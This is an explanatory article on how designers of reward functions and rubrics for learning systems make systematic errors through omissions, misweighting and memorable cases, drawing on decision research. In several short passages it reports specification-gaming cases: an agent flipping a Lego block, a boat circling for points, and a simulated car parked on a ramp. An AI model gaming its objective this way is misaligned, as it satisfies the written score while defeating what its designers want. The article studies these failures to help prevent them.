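# Systematic human errors in writing objectives for learning systems

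## What is an objective for a learning system, and when is an error in it systematic?

An objective for a learning system is a rule that turns the system's behaviour into a number, which training aims to increase. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots this way. A designer writes the rule as program code that awards points, a list of criteria for marking an answer, or an instruction in ordinary words. The two main forms are the reward function and the rubric.

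### Reward functions

Reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. It takes an action and arrives in a new state, and the reward function gives a number to that state or action. Training shapes the agent's behaviour so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the return becomes

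r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a designer wants a robot to carry parcels across a courtyard. The state is the square the robot is on, and the actions are moves to neighbouring squares. The designer writes a reward of 10 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Going straight through a flower bed takes three moves, so the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The paved path takes five moves and returns 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, so training will settle on the route through the flower bed. With γ = 1, both routes would return 10. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective the designer has written, even though it looks like a technical setting, and here it is the only part that rewards speed.

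### Rubrics

Good medical advice is harder to capture in a few lines of code, so designers increasingly use rubrics for tasks like that. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria for judging performance along several dimensions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns a rubric into a reward by having a language model mark each criterion 1 if it is met and 0 if it is not. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The paper labels each criterion Essential, Important or Optional, with hand-set weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

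A rubric for answers to a parent's question about a feverish child might have three criteria: the answer lists the signs that call for a doctor (Essential, 1.0), gives the right dose of medicine (Important, 0.7) and explains how to take a temperature (Optional, 0.3). The weights add up to 2.0. An answer that covers the warning signs and how to take a temperature but not the dose scores 1.3 ÷ 2.0 = 0.65, while one that covers the warning signs and the dose but not how to take a temperature scores 1.7 ÷ 2.0 = 0.85. Each answer gets one score, at the end, so no discounting is needed. A pass-or-fail test of a mathematical answer is the simplest case, a rubric with a single criterion.

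The people who design a rubric may not write its criteria themselves. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, language models drafted 7 to 20 criteria per question from reference answers. People still wrote the drafting instructions and set the weights, and could introduce errors in either.

### The true objective and the written one

The parcel designer did not want the flowers trampled. If trampling them is as bad as losing 3 points, and the robot enters the bed on its second move, the short route is worth 8.1 − 0.9 × 3 = 5.4 to the designer, less than the path's 6.6. This fuller scoring is the true objective, which covers everything the designer wants, including what the designer did not write down. Training uses the written objective, which researchers also call the proxy.

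*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines a written objective as misspecified whenever it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true one. Doubling every reward in the courtyard would preserve that order, so the robot's behaviour would not change. The survey also defines a "proxy gap", the true reward minus the written one, but this gap would be large even for the harmless doubling.

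A small omission from an objective can change how it ranks behaviors. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robotics task in which an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. A fuller objective would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one. The paper remarks that such criteria are easy to miss.

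Some gaps between the written and true objectives are deliberate. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) point out in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that engineers use clicks or watch time because nobody can readily measure a user's well-being. An agent of limited ability may even do better on the true objective when it trains on a different one. To tell whether a mismatch is a mistake, one has to rank the behaviour that the written objective leads to by the true objective.

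### Where error enters

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) divides the designer's work into deriving the outcomes of interest, choosing reward terms for them and fitting the weights. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) adds two factors that are easier to overlook, namely the world the designer has in mind while writing and how the designer expects the agent to respond. The designer can make a mistake in any of these.

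The most obvious place for an error is in what the designer lists. The designer can leave something out, as with the flower bed missing from the reward function. The fever rubric also omits something, since an answer that meets all three criteria and adds a dangerous falsehood scores a perfect 1.0. If the designer adds a criterion for avoiding misinformation, with the weight of 0.9 that Gunjal and colleagues give to such pitfalls, the same answer scores 2.0 ÷ 2.9, or 0.69. A designer can also list a poor stand-in for the right thing. In a traffic simulation by Pan and colleagues, the aim was short commutes but the reward was for high average speed. Small models merged the controlled car onto the highway. Larger ones parked it on the ramp permanently, so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down.

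Designers have more room for error when setting weights, but only up to a point. If the parcel designer remembers the flowers but sets the penalty at 1, the short route still returns 7.2 and the robot still crosses the bed. In this courtyard, any penalty below about 1.7 has the same result, and any penalty above that works as well as the true value of 3. Experiments by Pan and colleagues are consistent with this. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments and checked whether true performance fell as agents became more capable. It did for one of the four rewards with wrong weights, three of the four that left out or replaced something the designer cared about, and the one that measured the right thing over too small an area. Nine cases are few, and the researchers invented all of them, so the counts give some evidence about the consequences of each mistake but none about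 how often people make it.

An objective can also fail in situations the designer didn't imagine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe Alice, an engineer who wants her robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, and her reward function works for both. Then the robot meets lava, to which the reward function assigns an arbitrary value. Alice's tests could not have exposed the fault, because a reward function with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in every situation she tested.

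The last part is what the designer expects the system to do with the objective. Suppose the parcel designer tries to speed up learning by adding 2 points for every step on which the robot stands at the gate to the paved path, expecting the robot to pass through. A robot that does so on its first move and goes on to the door earns a return of 2 + 6.6 = 8.6. A robot that stays at the gate collects 2 points at every step forever, for a return of 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a worked example in which even a small reward for a useful intermediate state keeps the agent there. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and went in circles hitting the same blocks.

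### Random and systematic error

Any of these mistakes might be one person's slip or something most people do. Measurement science has terms for this difference. JCGM, the international committee that maintains them, defines systematic error as the part of an error that stays constant or changes predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. People generally assume that random error averages to zero.

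Suppose ten designers all want the flower-bed penalty to be 3, and each writes down a number.

| Kind of error | The ten written penalties | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 2.4, 3.6, 2.9, 3.2, 2.2, 3.9, 3.0, 2.6, 3.3, 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Random and systematic | 0.4, 1.6, 0.9, 1.2, 0.2, 1.9, 1.0, 0.6, 1.3, 0.9 | 1.0 |

The scatter is identical in the two groups. Where the errors are only random, averaging recovers the true penalty. Where every designer also sets the penalty 2 too low, averaging gives 1.0, and the robot goes through the flowers. The numbers in this example were chosen so that the scatter cancels exactly. With ten real designers and independent errors, about a third of it would remain. Asking more people would reduce the scatter further, but not the shortfall of 2. *Types of Measurement Error*, a guide from the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program for researchers who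 rely on what people report eating, likewise warns that repeat measurements do not reduce systematic error.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a case of scatter, or noise, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018). About fifty underwriters at an insurance company priced the same cases. Executives guessed that two underwriters would typically differ by 10 percent, but the actual figure was 50 percent. Kahneman expected that averaging the prices of twelve underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. He added that people who share a bias grow more confident in it because everyone around them agrees. Underwriters don't write objectives, so this is evidence about designers only by analogy. Still, a team reviewing its own rubric could easily take its members' agreement as a sign that the rubric is right when they have all missed the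 same problem.

Omissions naturally tend to err in one direction. Leaving out the flower bed is equivalent to giving it a penalty of zero, which is too low for anyone who cares about flowers. If five of ten designers forget the bed and the other five write 3, the average penalty is 1.5 and the robot crosses the bed. Pooling the ten designers' lists would protect the flowers here, since half the group remembered them, but it would not help with something that all ten forgot.

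These ideas are hard to apply to objectives in practice because there is no standard for what a designer wants, like the standard weight a laboratory uses to check its scales. Researchers need a stand-in, such as the designer's judgement after seeing more options or the resulting behaviour. They also have to separate error from honest disagreement, because ten people who feel differently about flowers will produce scatter even if none of them has made a mistake.

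### Working backwards from what the designer wrote

Reward inference is the attempt to estimate the true objective from what a person wrote, did or chose. It rests on a designer model, which gives, for each true objective a designer might have, the probability of writing each possible objective. Bayes' rule then runs the model in reverse:

P(true | written) ∝ P(written | true) × P(true)

The last term is how plausible each true objective was beforehand. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) sets out a general form for such models. The person picks from a set of options, and the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with how good its results are by the true objective. A parameter called beta sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they nearly always choose the best option. Inverse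 reward design applies this idea to written reward functions. Lowering beta makes mistakes more likely in general, but two equally bad mistakes remain equally likely. Beta can therefore describe random scatter, but not a tendency to make one kind of mistake more often than another that is equally bad.

Because of that limitation, the distinction between random and systematic error matters for inference, since an error missing from the designer model is read as a preference. For the ten designers who want a penalty of 3 but write about 1, suppose the model allows only for random scatter, so that a designer who wants 1 writes about 1 with probability 0.6, and a designer who wants 3 does so with probability 0.05. One written objective then favours 1 over 3 by 12 to 1. Ten independent ones favour it by 12¹⁰ to 1, or around sixty billion to 1, so more evidence only increases confidence in the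 wrong answer. If the model includes the usual shortfall of 2, the same ten numbers point to 3. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the everyday example of a smoker who smokes daily while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as a choice with some noise in it misses that wish. Their study concerns personal decisions, so it is again an analogy for designers, but the arithmetic of the inference is the same.

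## How much of what they want do people leave out?

When people list what they want from a decision, they leave out about half of what they later agree matters to them. The main evidence comes from business students choosing schools and internships, so it applies to designers only by analogy. But both students and designers have to list what they want from memory.

### Listing first, recognising afterwards

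Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, ran three studies with the same four steps. Participants first listed every objective that mattered to them in a decision. They then read a master list of about thirty possible objectives and ticked the ones relevant to them. Next they matched their own entries to the ticked items, and one entry could match several items. Ticked items with a match counted as self-generated, and the rest as only recognised. Finally, participants ranked or rated the importance of the ticked items. The standard for what a participant should have listed is their own judgement after seeing the master list.

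In Study 1, full-time MBA students imagined choosing a business school, as they had all recently done. They wrote 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list. Study 2 repeated this with executive MBA students and a master list of 31. The students in Study 3 were looking for summer internships. They had a week to think about their objectives, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they did no better.

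| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Business school | Business school | Internship |
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share left out | 56% | 54% | 53% |
| Missed their top objective | 10% | 35% | no ranking |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | no ranking |

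The paper also describes a business case from the mid-1990s, when Keeney helped Seagate Software, a company newly assembled from about a dozen acquired firms, work out its objectives. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with headings such as customers and shareholders, and sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had supplied 14 of them, or 36 percent, and only one had supplied more than half.

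When the executives saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. Agreeing in a meeting is a weaker test than ticking boxes in private, because an executive may go along with a colleague's aim, so the 36 percent is not strictly comparable with the students' figures. Sustaining growth and building integrated software each came from nine of the twelve executives, and no objective came from all twelve. Three objectives came from only one executive each: recognising employees' achievements, being a good corporate citizen and letting customers concentrate on their core business. If Keeney had interviewed only six of the twelve, chosen at random, he would have had an even chance of missing each of those three.

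### Did the master list create the objectives?

Ticking a box takes almost no effort, and most items on a master list sound reasonable. The students might have ticked items they hardly cared about, which would make their own lists look less complete than they were.

Study 3 tested this about five days after participants had ticked objectives on the master list, by asking them to rate each of their objectives from 1 to 9. Bond and colleagues added a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, which had appeared on nobody's list and averaged 2.9. They also added a baseline, improving communication skills, which was on the master list but which only five people had ticked. It averaged 4.7. The objectives that participants had only recognised averaged 6.8, against 7.4 for the ones they had written themselves. So participants did not simply approve of whatever they read, and the objectives they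 had missed mattered a good deal to them.

People might also rank their own entries high to look competent, or rank the recognised ones high after noticing how many they had missed. In Study 2, participants therefore ranked the objectives by email a week later, when they were less likely to remember which entries were their own. Within each person's top ten, recognised objectives had an average rank of 5.8 and self-generated ones 5.1, where 1 is the most important. However, the delay protects only the order within the ten from these biases, because participants had picked the ten in the first session, straight after the matching.

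The paper describes the omitted objectives as almost as important as the listed ones. The ratings support this, but it overstates the case for people's most important objectives. If importance had no effect on what people wrote down, they would have left out their top objective about as often as any other, in about 55 percent of cases. The actual figures were 10 and 35 percent, so people do tend to write down what matters most to them, but not reliably.

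The share left out also depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list had separate entries for a prestigious internship, a respected company and a better résumé, and a student who had written "prestige" might match it to only one of them. Some participants also matched items loosely, which Bond and colleagues think made people's lists look more complete than they were. One participant, for example, matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" to an item about meeting senior managers. On the other hand, participants in Study 1 wrote an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the master list, and the researchers dropped these from the analysis. Counting them as self-generated would cut the share left out from 56 to 49 percent. "About half" is a reasonable summary for master lists of this kind, but the share may differ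 for other lists.

Some of the omissions may not matter. The studies did not separate ends from means, so a student who wrote "a good job after graduation" but forgot "networking contacts" counts as having left something out. In a reward function, adding the missing means could do harm, as the 2 points for standing at the gate did in the courtyard. The paper also offers no direct evidence that incomplete lists led to worse decisions, though the experiments of Pan and colleagues offer some for reward functions.

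### Shallow lists and narrow lists

The 2008 paper argued that laziness was not the cause. If it were, the people who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognised the most, producing a negative correlation. The correlation in Study 1 was slightly positive, at 0.18, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak check, because a conscientious person may both write more and tick more, which would hide the effect of laziness in others. The week of thinking time in Study 3 is better evidence. But the same team's next paper found that effort matters a good deal.

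Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, began by asking people why they had missed objectives. Students listed their objectives for buying a poster, ticked objectives on a master list of 36, and then explained why the two sets differed. In 36 percent of the 78 usable answers, students blamed shallow thinking, such as not having thought the question through. In another 49 percent, they blamed narrow thinking, meaning they had fixed on a few aspects of the choice. In 6 percent, they said they could not put their objectives into words, in 5 percent they saw no need to list any, and in the rest they had misunderstood the task. People are not always right about why their memory failed, so these figures are suggestive at best.

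The authors also checked the 2008 data for whether people drew their objectives from only a few categories. They sorted each master list into four categories, then ranked the categories for each participant by how many objectives the participant had written in them. In one study, the fullest category held an average of 2.60 self-generated objectives and the emptiest held 0.58, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 predicted by their model of random listing. They took this as strong evidence that people stay within a few categories.

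The gap between categories is weaker evidence of narrow thinking than it looks, because ranking the categories by the number of objectives written produces much of the gap by itself. Suppose a participant ticks twelve objectives, three in each of four categories, and had written down six of them at random. On average, the fullest category will contain 2.4 of the six and the emptiest 0.6, even though the participant was not thinking narrowly. The observed numbers are close to these. The case for narrowness therefore rests mainly on what people reported and on which prompts helped them.

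Bond and colleagues tested several prompts. In one test, twenty doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic and then got a second page divided into categories, such as personal objectives after graduating. On average, they listed 7.25 objectives at first and added 4.5 on the second page. Only 2.9 of the additions matched a new item on the master list, about a quarter of what the students had missed the first time. The students rated the added objectives nearly as important as the original ones (7.3 against 7.7 on the nine-point scale).

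That study could not separate the effect of the categories from the effect of a second attempt. In the next study, 158 MBA students had only one attempt. Those who saw category names wrote an average of 12.7 objectives, against 9.2 for those who started with a blank page, but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 they had missed. The category names made the lists more detailed but no more complete. A third group started with four examples: school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing course. These students recognised 10.8 missed objectives, almost three more than those who started with a blank page. Memory research has similarly found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall. A team that opens a drafting session with a few sample criteria may overlook more of its other criteria.

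In the largest experiment, 295 MBA students tried a second time to list their objectives for an internship, each after receiving one of six instructions. Five of the six began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives and that the missing ones are just as important.

| Instruction for the second attempt | Objectives added | People who added any |
|---|---|---|
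| Review your list (no warning) | 0.55 | 20.0% |
| Warning | 2.77 | 87.7% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 86.5% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94.0% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 86.7% |
| Warning, with category names | 3.56 | 81.4% |

The students started with an average of 6.39 objectives. Simply asking them to check the list led to almost no additions, presumably because most of them believed it was complete. The warning had the largest effect, and a numerical target increased the additions further. Adding category names to the warning did not reliably increase them any more. These counts include everything the students wrote, and the dissertation study suggests that perhaps a third of such additions repeat an earlier entry or match nothing on the master list.

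This experiment is also the best evidence against the suspicion about master lists. The students added these objectives before seeing any master list, and rated them about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28). So people already have at least some of the objectives they leave out. Students who had already chosen an internship listed no more objectives than those still looking, so experience with the decision made no difference. All of these results come from the same three researchers, and nearly all from students, so a test on people who write objectives for a living would be more useful than another business-school sample.

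### Why a gap is hard to see

The students who only reviewed their lists were judging whether anything else mattered. Related research on probability suggests that people are bad at judging what a list leaves out. That research concerns broken cars and sick patients, so it too applies to designers by analogy.

A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw the tree with three of the main branches missing. Someone who would give those three branches 40 cases and "all other problems"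 5 should now give "all other problems" 45. Instead, people were largely insensitive to what was missing, and experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake as students. Splitting one branch into two also made it seem more important.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, compared three explanations: that missing causes do not come to mind, that the branch labels are ambiguous, and that people trust the tree to be complete. They judged the first to be the broadest threat. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that such explanations are not enough. They propose that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. With seven branches, each would start at 14 percent. If three are removed, "all other problems" would start at 25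 percent, although it now covers four of the original seven branches and should start at 57 percent. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated an earlier experiment on this idea in a preregistered study. Their results supported the idea, but the effect depended more on context than they had expected.

Knowledge of the subject reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports experiments in which people who knew more about the subject were less misled by a pruned tree but still did not adjust fully. Fox and Clemen likewise found that the bias shrank with knowledge but was still present in leading experts on decision analysis.

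Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A))

where s is the support. Unpacking a description, by naming the possibilities inside it, generally raises its support. If the named faults in a car have a support of 6 and "everything else" has 2, then "everything else" gets a probability of 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percent. If naming some of its contents raises its support to 4, the probability becomes 4 ÷ 10, or 40 percent, although nothing about the car has changed.

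Doctors show the effect too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half judged the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent. The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. They gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, and gave gastroenteritis 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

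The longer list may simply have reminded the doctors of appendicitis, but reminding cannot explain the result of another of the paper's experiments. Each of 52 physicians judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart patient, from dying in hospital to surviving more than ten years. The four outcomes cover every possibility, so the average judgements should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 164. Physicians already know that a patient might live for five years, so attention alone must have raised the figures. A checklist could both remind a designer of what was missing and make whatever it names seem more important than it is.

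Unpacking a possibility into examples does not always raise its judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked students questions such as how likely it was that a girl who loved her stuffed animals hated some types of pets. Across all the questions, the average answer was 56.2 percent with no example, 57.3 percent with a typical one, such as tarantulas, and 44.6 percent with an untypical one, such as horses. They call the usual unpacking effect "not a robust phenomenon" and point out that the successful demonstrations involved possibilities people might not have considered, such as a hung jury as one way for a trial to end without a guilty verdict. If they are right, a prompt is useful to a designer mainly when it names something the designer would not have thought of.

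### Forgotten, taken for granted or never imagined

Designers omit things for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one reason can be useless for another.

Forgetting is the best documented reason that people leave out objectives. The designer cares about the flower bed and would say so if anyone mentioned flowers, but did not think of them. The experiments of Bond and colleagues suggest an easy procedure in which the designer writes a list alone, assumes it contains only half of the objectives, and tries to double it. Categories and other people's lists can come afterward, since seeing them earlier may narrow the designer's thinking. For groups, Bond and colleagues recommend that each member follow this procedure before any discussion. The members then merge their lists by taking turns to suggest one objective at a time, which may bring up objectives that nobody had listed. Bond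 and colleagues also advise against scoring options on every objective listed, because counting both a means and its end would count the same benefit twice.

Wants that are too obvious to state are harder to study with this method. None of the 29 entries on the internship master list was a safe office or wages paid on time. Students surely want both, but the researchers did not think to include them, so they were not counted as omissions. A human adviser would assume them, whereas a learning system gets only what is in the written objective, so the laboratory figures may understate the problem for designers. Telling designers to try harder is unlikely to help, because they don't think their list is incomplete. Looking for the worst behaviour that would still earn full marks should help more. The flipped Lego block is one example, and the answer about the feverish child that contained a dangerous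 falsehood is another. Many obvious wants also recur across tasks, so a team could write them down once and attach them to every objective. Rubrics with missing criteria have the same problem.

Designers also leave out things they never imagined, like the lava in Alice's case, and no amount of recall will produce them. A master list can supply some, so the objectives people only recognised in the 2008 studies are probably a mixture of the forgotten and the new. Pooling helps if somebody in the group has come across lava before. Bond and colleagues also suggest trial periods, in which people find out what they care about by living with an option for a while. For a designer, that would mean watching a trained system before relying on it. Alice did test her robot, but only on grass and dirt. For situations that neither the designer nor the tests have covered, a method that interprets the written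 objective can still allow for omissions. It can treat the missing lava penalty as a sign that Alice had not thought about lava, rather than that she did not mind it.

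## Do memorable cases get too much influence?

A designer who forgets the flower bed gives it too little weight. Designers can also give too much weight to whatever they remember best, such as last week's accident or the one answer that drew an angry complaint. Psychologists have studied this as availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when examples are easy to recall for some other reason.

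### Famous names and third letters

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recordings of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. One group of 86 people wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people judged whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them chose the sex with the famous names, even though it had fewer names.

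In a better-known experiment from the same paper, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in the middle. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of this research, which succeeded. The 2016 project Many Labs 3 gave the letter question to about 2,900 people and found the same bias, with an effect of half a standard deviation.

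That repeat is good evidence of what people answer, but weaker evidence of why. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and Tversky and Kahneman chose all five of their letters from those eight. Someone who knew that most consonants are more common at the start of words, and applied that to every letter, would get all five wrong without trying to recall any words. The famous-names experiment supports the explanation better because it measured recall as well as judgement.

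Neither experiment involved designers, so both are evidence about designers only by analogy. But designers make the same kind of judgement when they decide which situations an objective must handle well.

### Writing a rule with one case in view

Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), applied this research to judges. In common-law countries such as the United States, judges make much of the law while deciding individual disputes. Lawyers traditionally consider this a strength, since a real dispute shows how a rule works in practice. Schauer's argument against that view has four premises:

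1. A court that decides a case also makes a rule. Even the reason it gives is more general than the decision, and later courts are expected to follow it.
2. A good rule gives the best results over all the cases it will govern, so whoever writes it has to estimate what those cases will be like.
3. The case at hand seems more typical than it is. It is the easiest one to think of, it serves as the starting point for imagining others, and its striking features direct attention to cases that share them.
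4. The judge also has to settle the case, and wants to do right by the people in the courtroom. That favours whichever rule gives the right result for them.

Schauer concludes that rules made this way will tend to suit the first case better than later ones. One of his examples is a 1999 case in which the US Supreme Court had to decide what expert testimony trial courts should admit. The expert blamed a tyre's failure on a manufacturing defect, although the tyre was bald and had been badly repaired more than once. Schauer thinks the court wrote a rule for bogus experts without any serious data on how common they are. He admits that his examples may be unrepresentative, and offers them only to show that the problem can occur.

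The argument about judges applies to designers only by analogy, but its first three premises carry over easily. Suppose the designer of the fever rubric reads an alarming answer that told the parent of a feverish three-week-old baby to wait a day. Babies that young need urgent care, so the designer adds an Essential criterion for urging an immediate trip to hospital, with a weight of 1.0, which brings the total weight to 3.0. Most questions, however, are about older children. For a healthy eight-year-old with a mild fever, an answer that meets the three original criteria and sensibly recommends staying at home scores 2.0 ÷ 3.0, or 0.67. An answer that leaves out the dose of medicine and sends the child to hospital scores 2.3 ÷ 3.0, or 0.77. If one question in a hundred concerns a young baby, the designer has made the scoring worse for ninety-nine questions in order to correct it for one.

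Later corrections may not help. Schauer points out that a rule is usually good if it is right 99 percent of the time, but a court that sees only the other 1 percent will think it needs changing. Clear cases tend to settle before they reach a court that could change the rule. A designer who works from bug reports has a similar problem, because nobody files a report about an answer that was scored correctly.

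Designers have some advantages over judges. They can try a new criterion on a thousand stored answers before adopting it and delete it later without overturning a precedent. But a later judge can decide that an old rule was never meant for the facts at hand, whereas training applies the hospital criterion to every answer.

### What drafting in the abstract misses

A designer who ignored individual cases would make other mistakes. *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, Rachlinski's reply to Schauer, lists laws that people used in ways legislators had failed to foresee. Congress wrote the racketeering law RICO to fight the Mafia, and litigants later used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Congress also created a minimum tax to catch a small number of wealthy people who paid nothing, and a government report later estimated that it might reach seventeen million taxpayers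 by 2010. The boat-racing reward failed in much the same way. Its designers could hardly have predicted from the reward function alone that the boat would circle, but they could see it as soon as they watched the agent play.

Concrete cases also make it easier to check a rule. Rachlinski describes a puzzle with four cards that show E, F, 3 and 8, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back, you must turn over E and 8, but fewer than 25 percent of people get this right. About 75 percent solve a puzzle that uses the same logic but asks which drinkers in a bar might be under age. A designer may therefore spot flaws in a criterion more easily by asking which particular answers would break it.

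Schauer responds that the experiments on availability already allow for the useful information in a vivid case, so the distortion they find is a net effect. This doesn't quite follow, because the famous-names experiment compared people's judgements with the true counts. To show that seeing a case does more harm than good, an experiment would have to compare rules written by people who had seen one with rules written by people who had not, and test both sets on many new cases.

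Schauer concedes that people who draft in the abstract may also have a vivid case in mind, and he offers only as a hypothesis that a real case distorts more than an imagined one. Rachlinski's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls where buried chemical waste leaked into gardens and basements in the late 1970s. Congress responded with a law that made everyone involved with a waste site liable for cleaning it up, however careful they had been. This suited Love Canal, where families lived on top of waste dumped by a single company that could pay for the cleanup. At many other sites, some of the companies were bankrupt, so the remaining companies had to pay the bankrupt ones' share, and land where nobody lived had to meet standards suitable for housing.

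Rachlinski compares this to overfitting, in which a statistical model matches its original data so closely that it predicts new data badly. In his view, availability explains why Congress acted on waste, but not why the law fitted Love Canal so closely. The same distinction applies to objectives, because after an alarming incident a designer may give the whole category of risk too much weight or may write a criterion that copies the details of the incident. Lowering the weight would help only with the first mistake.

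Designers need ways to use cases without relying on just one. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, another reply to Schauer, Sherwin accepts that judges are prone to these biases but argues that looking up earlier decisions and comparing their facts gives them a wider view. Sherwin has no data on how well this works. Schauer recommends that courts rule narrowly until they have seen more cases. For the fever rubric, a narrow ruling would be a hospital criterion that applies only to babies under three months. Rescoring a collection of old answers after every change would be the equivalent of looking up precedents. That collection should include ordinary answers as well as the ones that drew complaints, just as Schauer says speed limits shouldn't be judged only by the drivers who contest their tickets.

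### When it makes sense to dwell on the extreme

Some overweighting of memorable cases may be a sensible use of limited time. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) starts from the idea that people evaluate an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If people imagined outcomes in proportion to how likely they are, they would often miss the one that matters most.

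Their example is Russian roulette. The player has a 5 in 6 chance of a thrill worth 1 point and a 1 in 6 chance of death, valued at minus a billion. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would need 51 of them to be 99.99 percent sure of declining. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, even a 50 percent chance of considering it would take almost 700,000 imagined outcomes. Lieder and colleagues show that a better method is to imagine each outcome o with a probability proportional to

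p(o) × |u(o)|

where p is its probability and u is how much better or worse it is than not taking the action. Death then comes to mind first more than 99.99 percent of the time, and one imagined outcome is enough. The method partly corrects for its own bias by giving extreme outcomes less weight when it averages them. With a single imagined outcome there is nothing to average, so the player estimates the value of the game at minus a billion, about six times worse than its true average. The player still makes the right choice.

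This defence is weaker for someone writing an objective. The roulette player only has to decide whether to play, so the size of the exaggeration doesn't matter. A designer who writes down a penalty passes the exaggeration on to the system. Suppose the robot slides off the paved path into a pond on one trip in a thousand, and each accident takes 300 points off the return. This lowers the path's average return by 0.3 points to 6.3, still better than the 5.4 of the route through the flowers. A designer who has just pulled the robot out of the water might think the accident ten times as likely as it is, and write a penalty of 3 for taking the path. The path would then return only 3.6, and the robot would trample the flowers on every trip, even with the flower penalty correctly set at 3.

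The theory also predicts how large the exaggeration should be. If someone imagines s outcomes, the relative overestimate of an event's frequency is approximately

(1 ÷ s) × (c − 1 ÷ |u − ū|)

where ū is the usual value of an outcome and c is a constant that sets the upper limit. The overestimate grows as the event departs further from the usual, and halves when s doubles. Applied to designers, which is an inference, this means that they should overweight dramatic failures most when they are in a hurry and have considered few cases. An unusually brilliant output should have the same effect as an unusually bad one. Dull, frequent faults should get too little attention.

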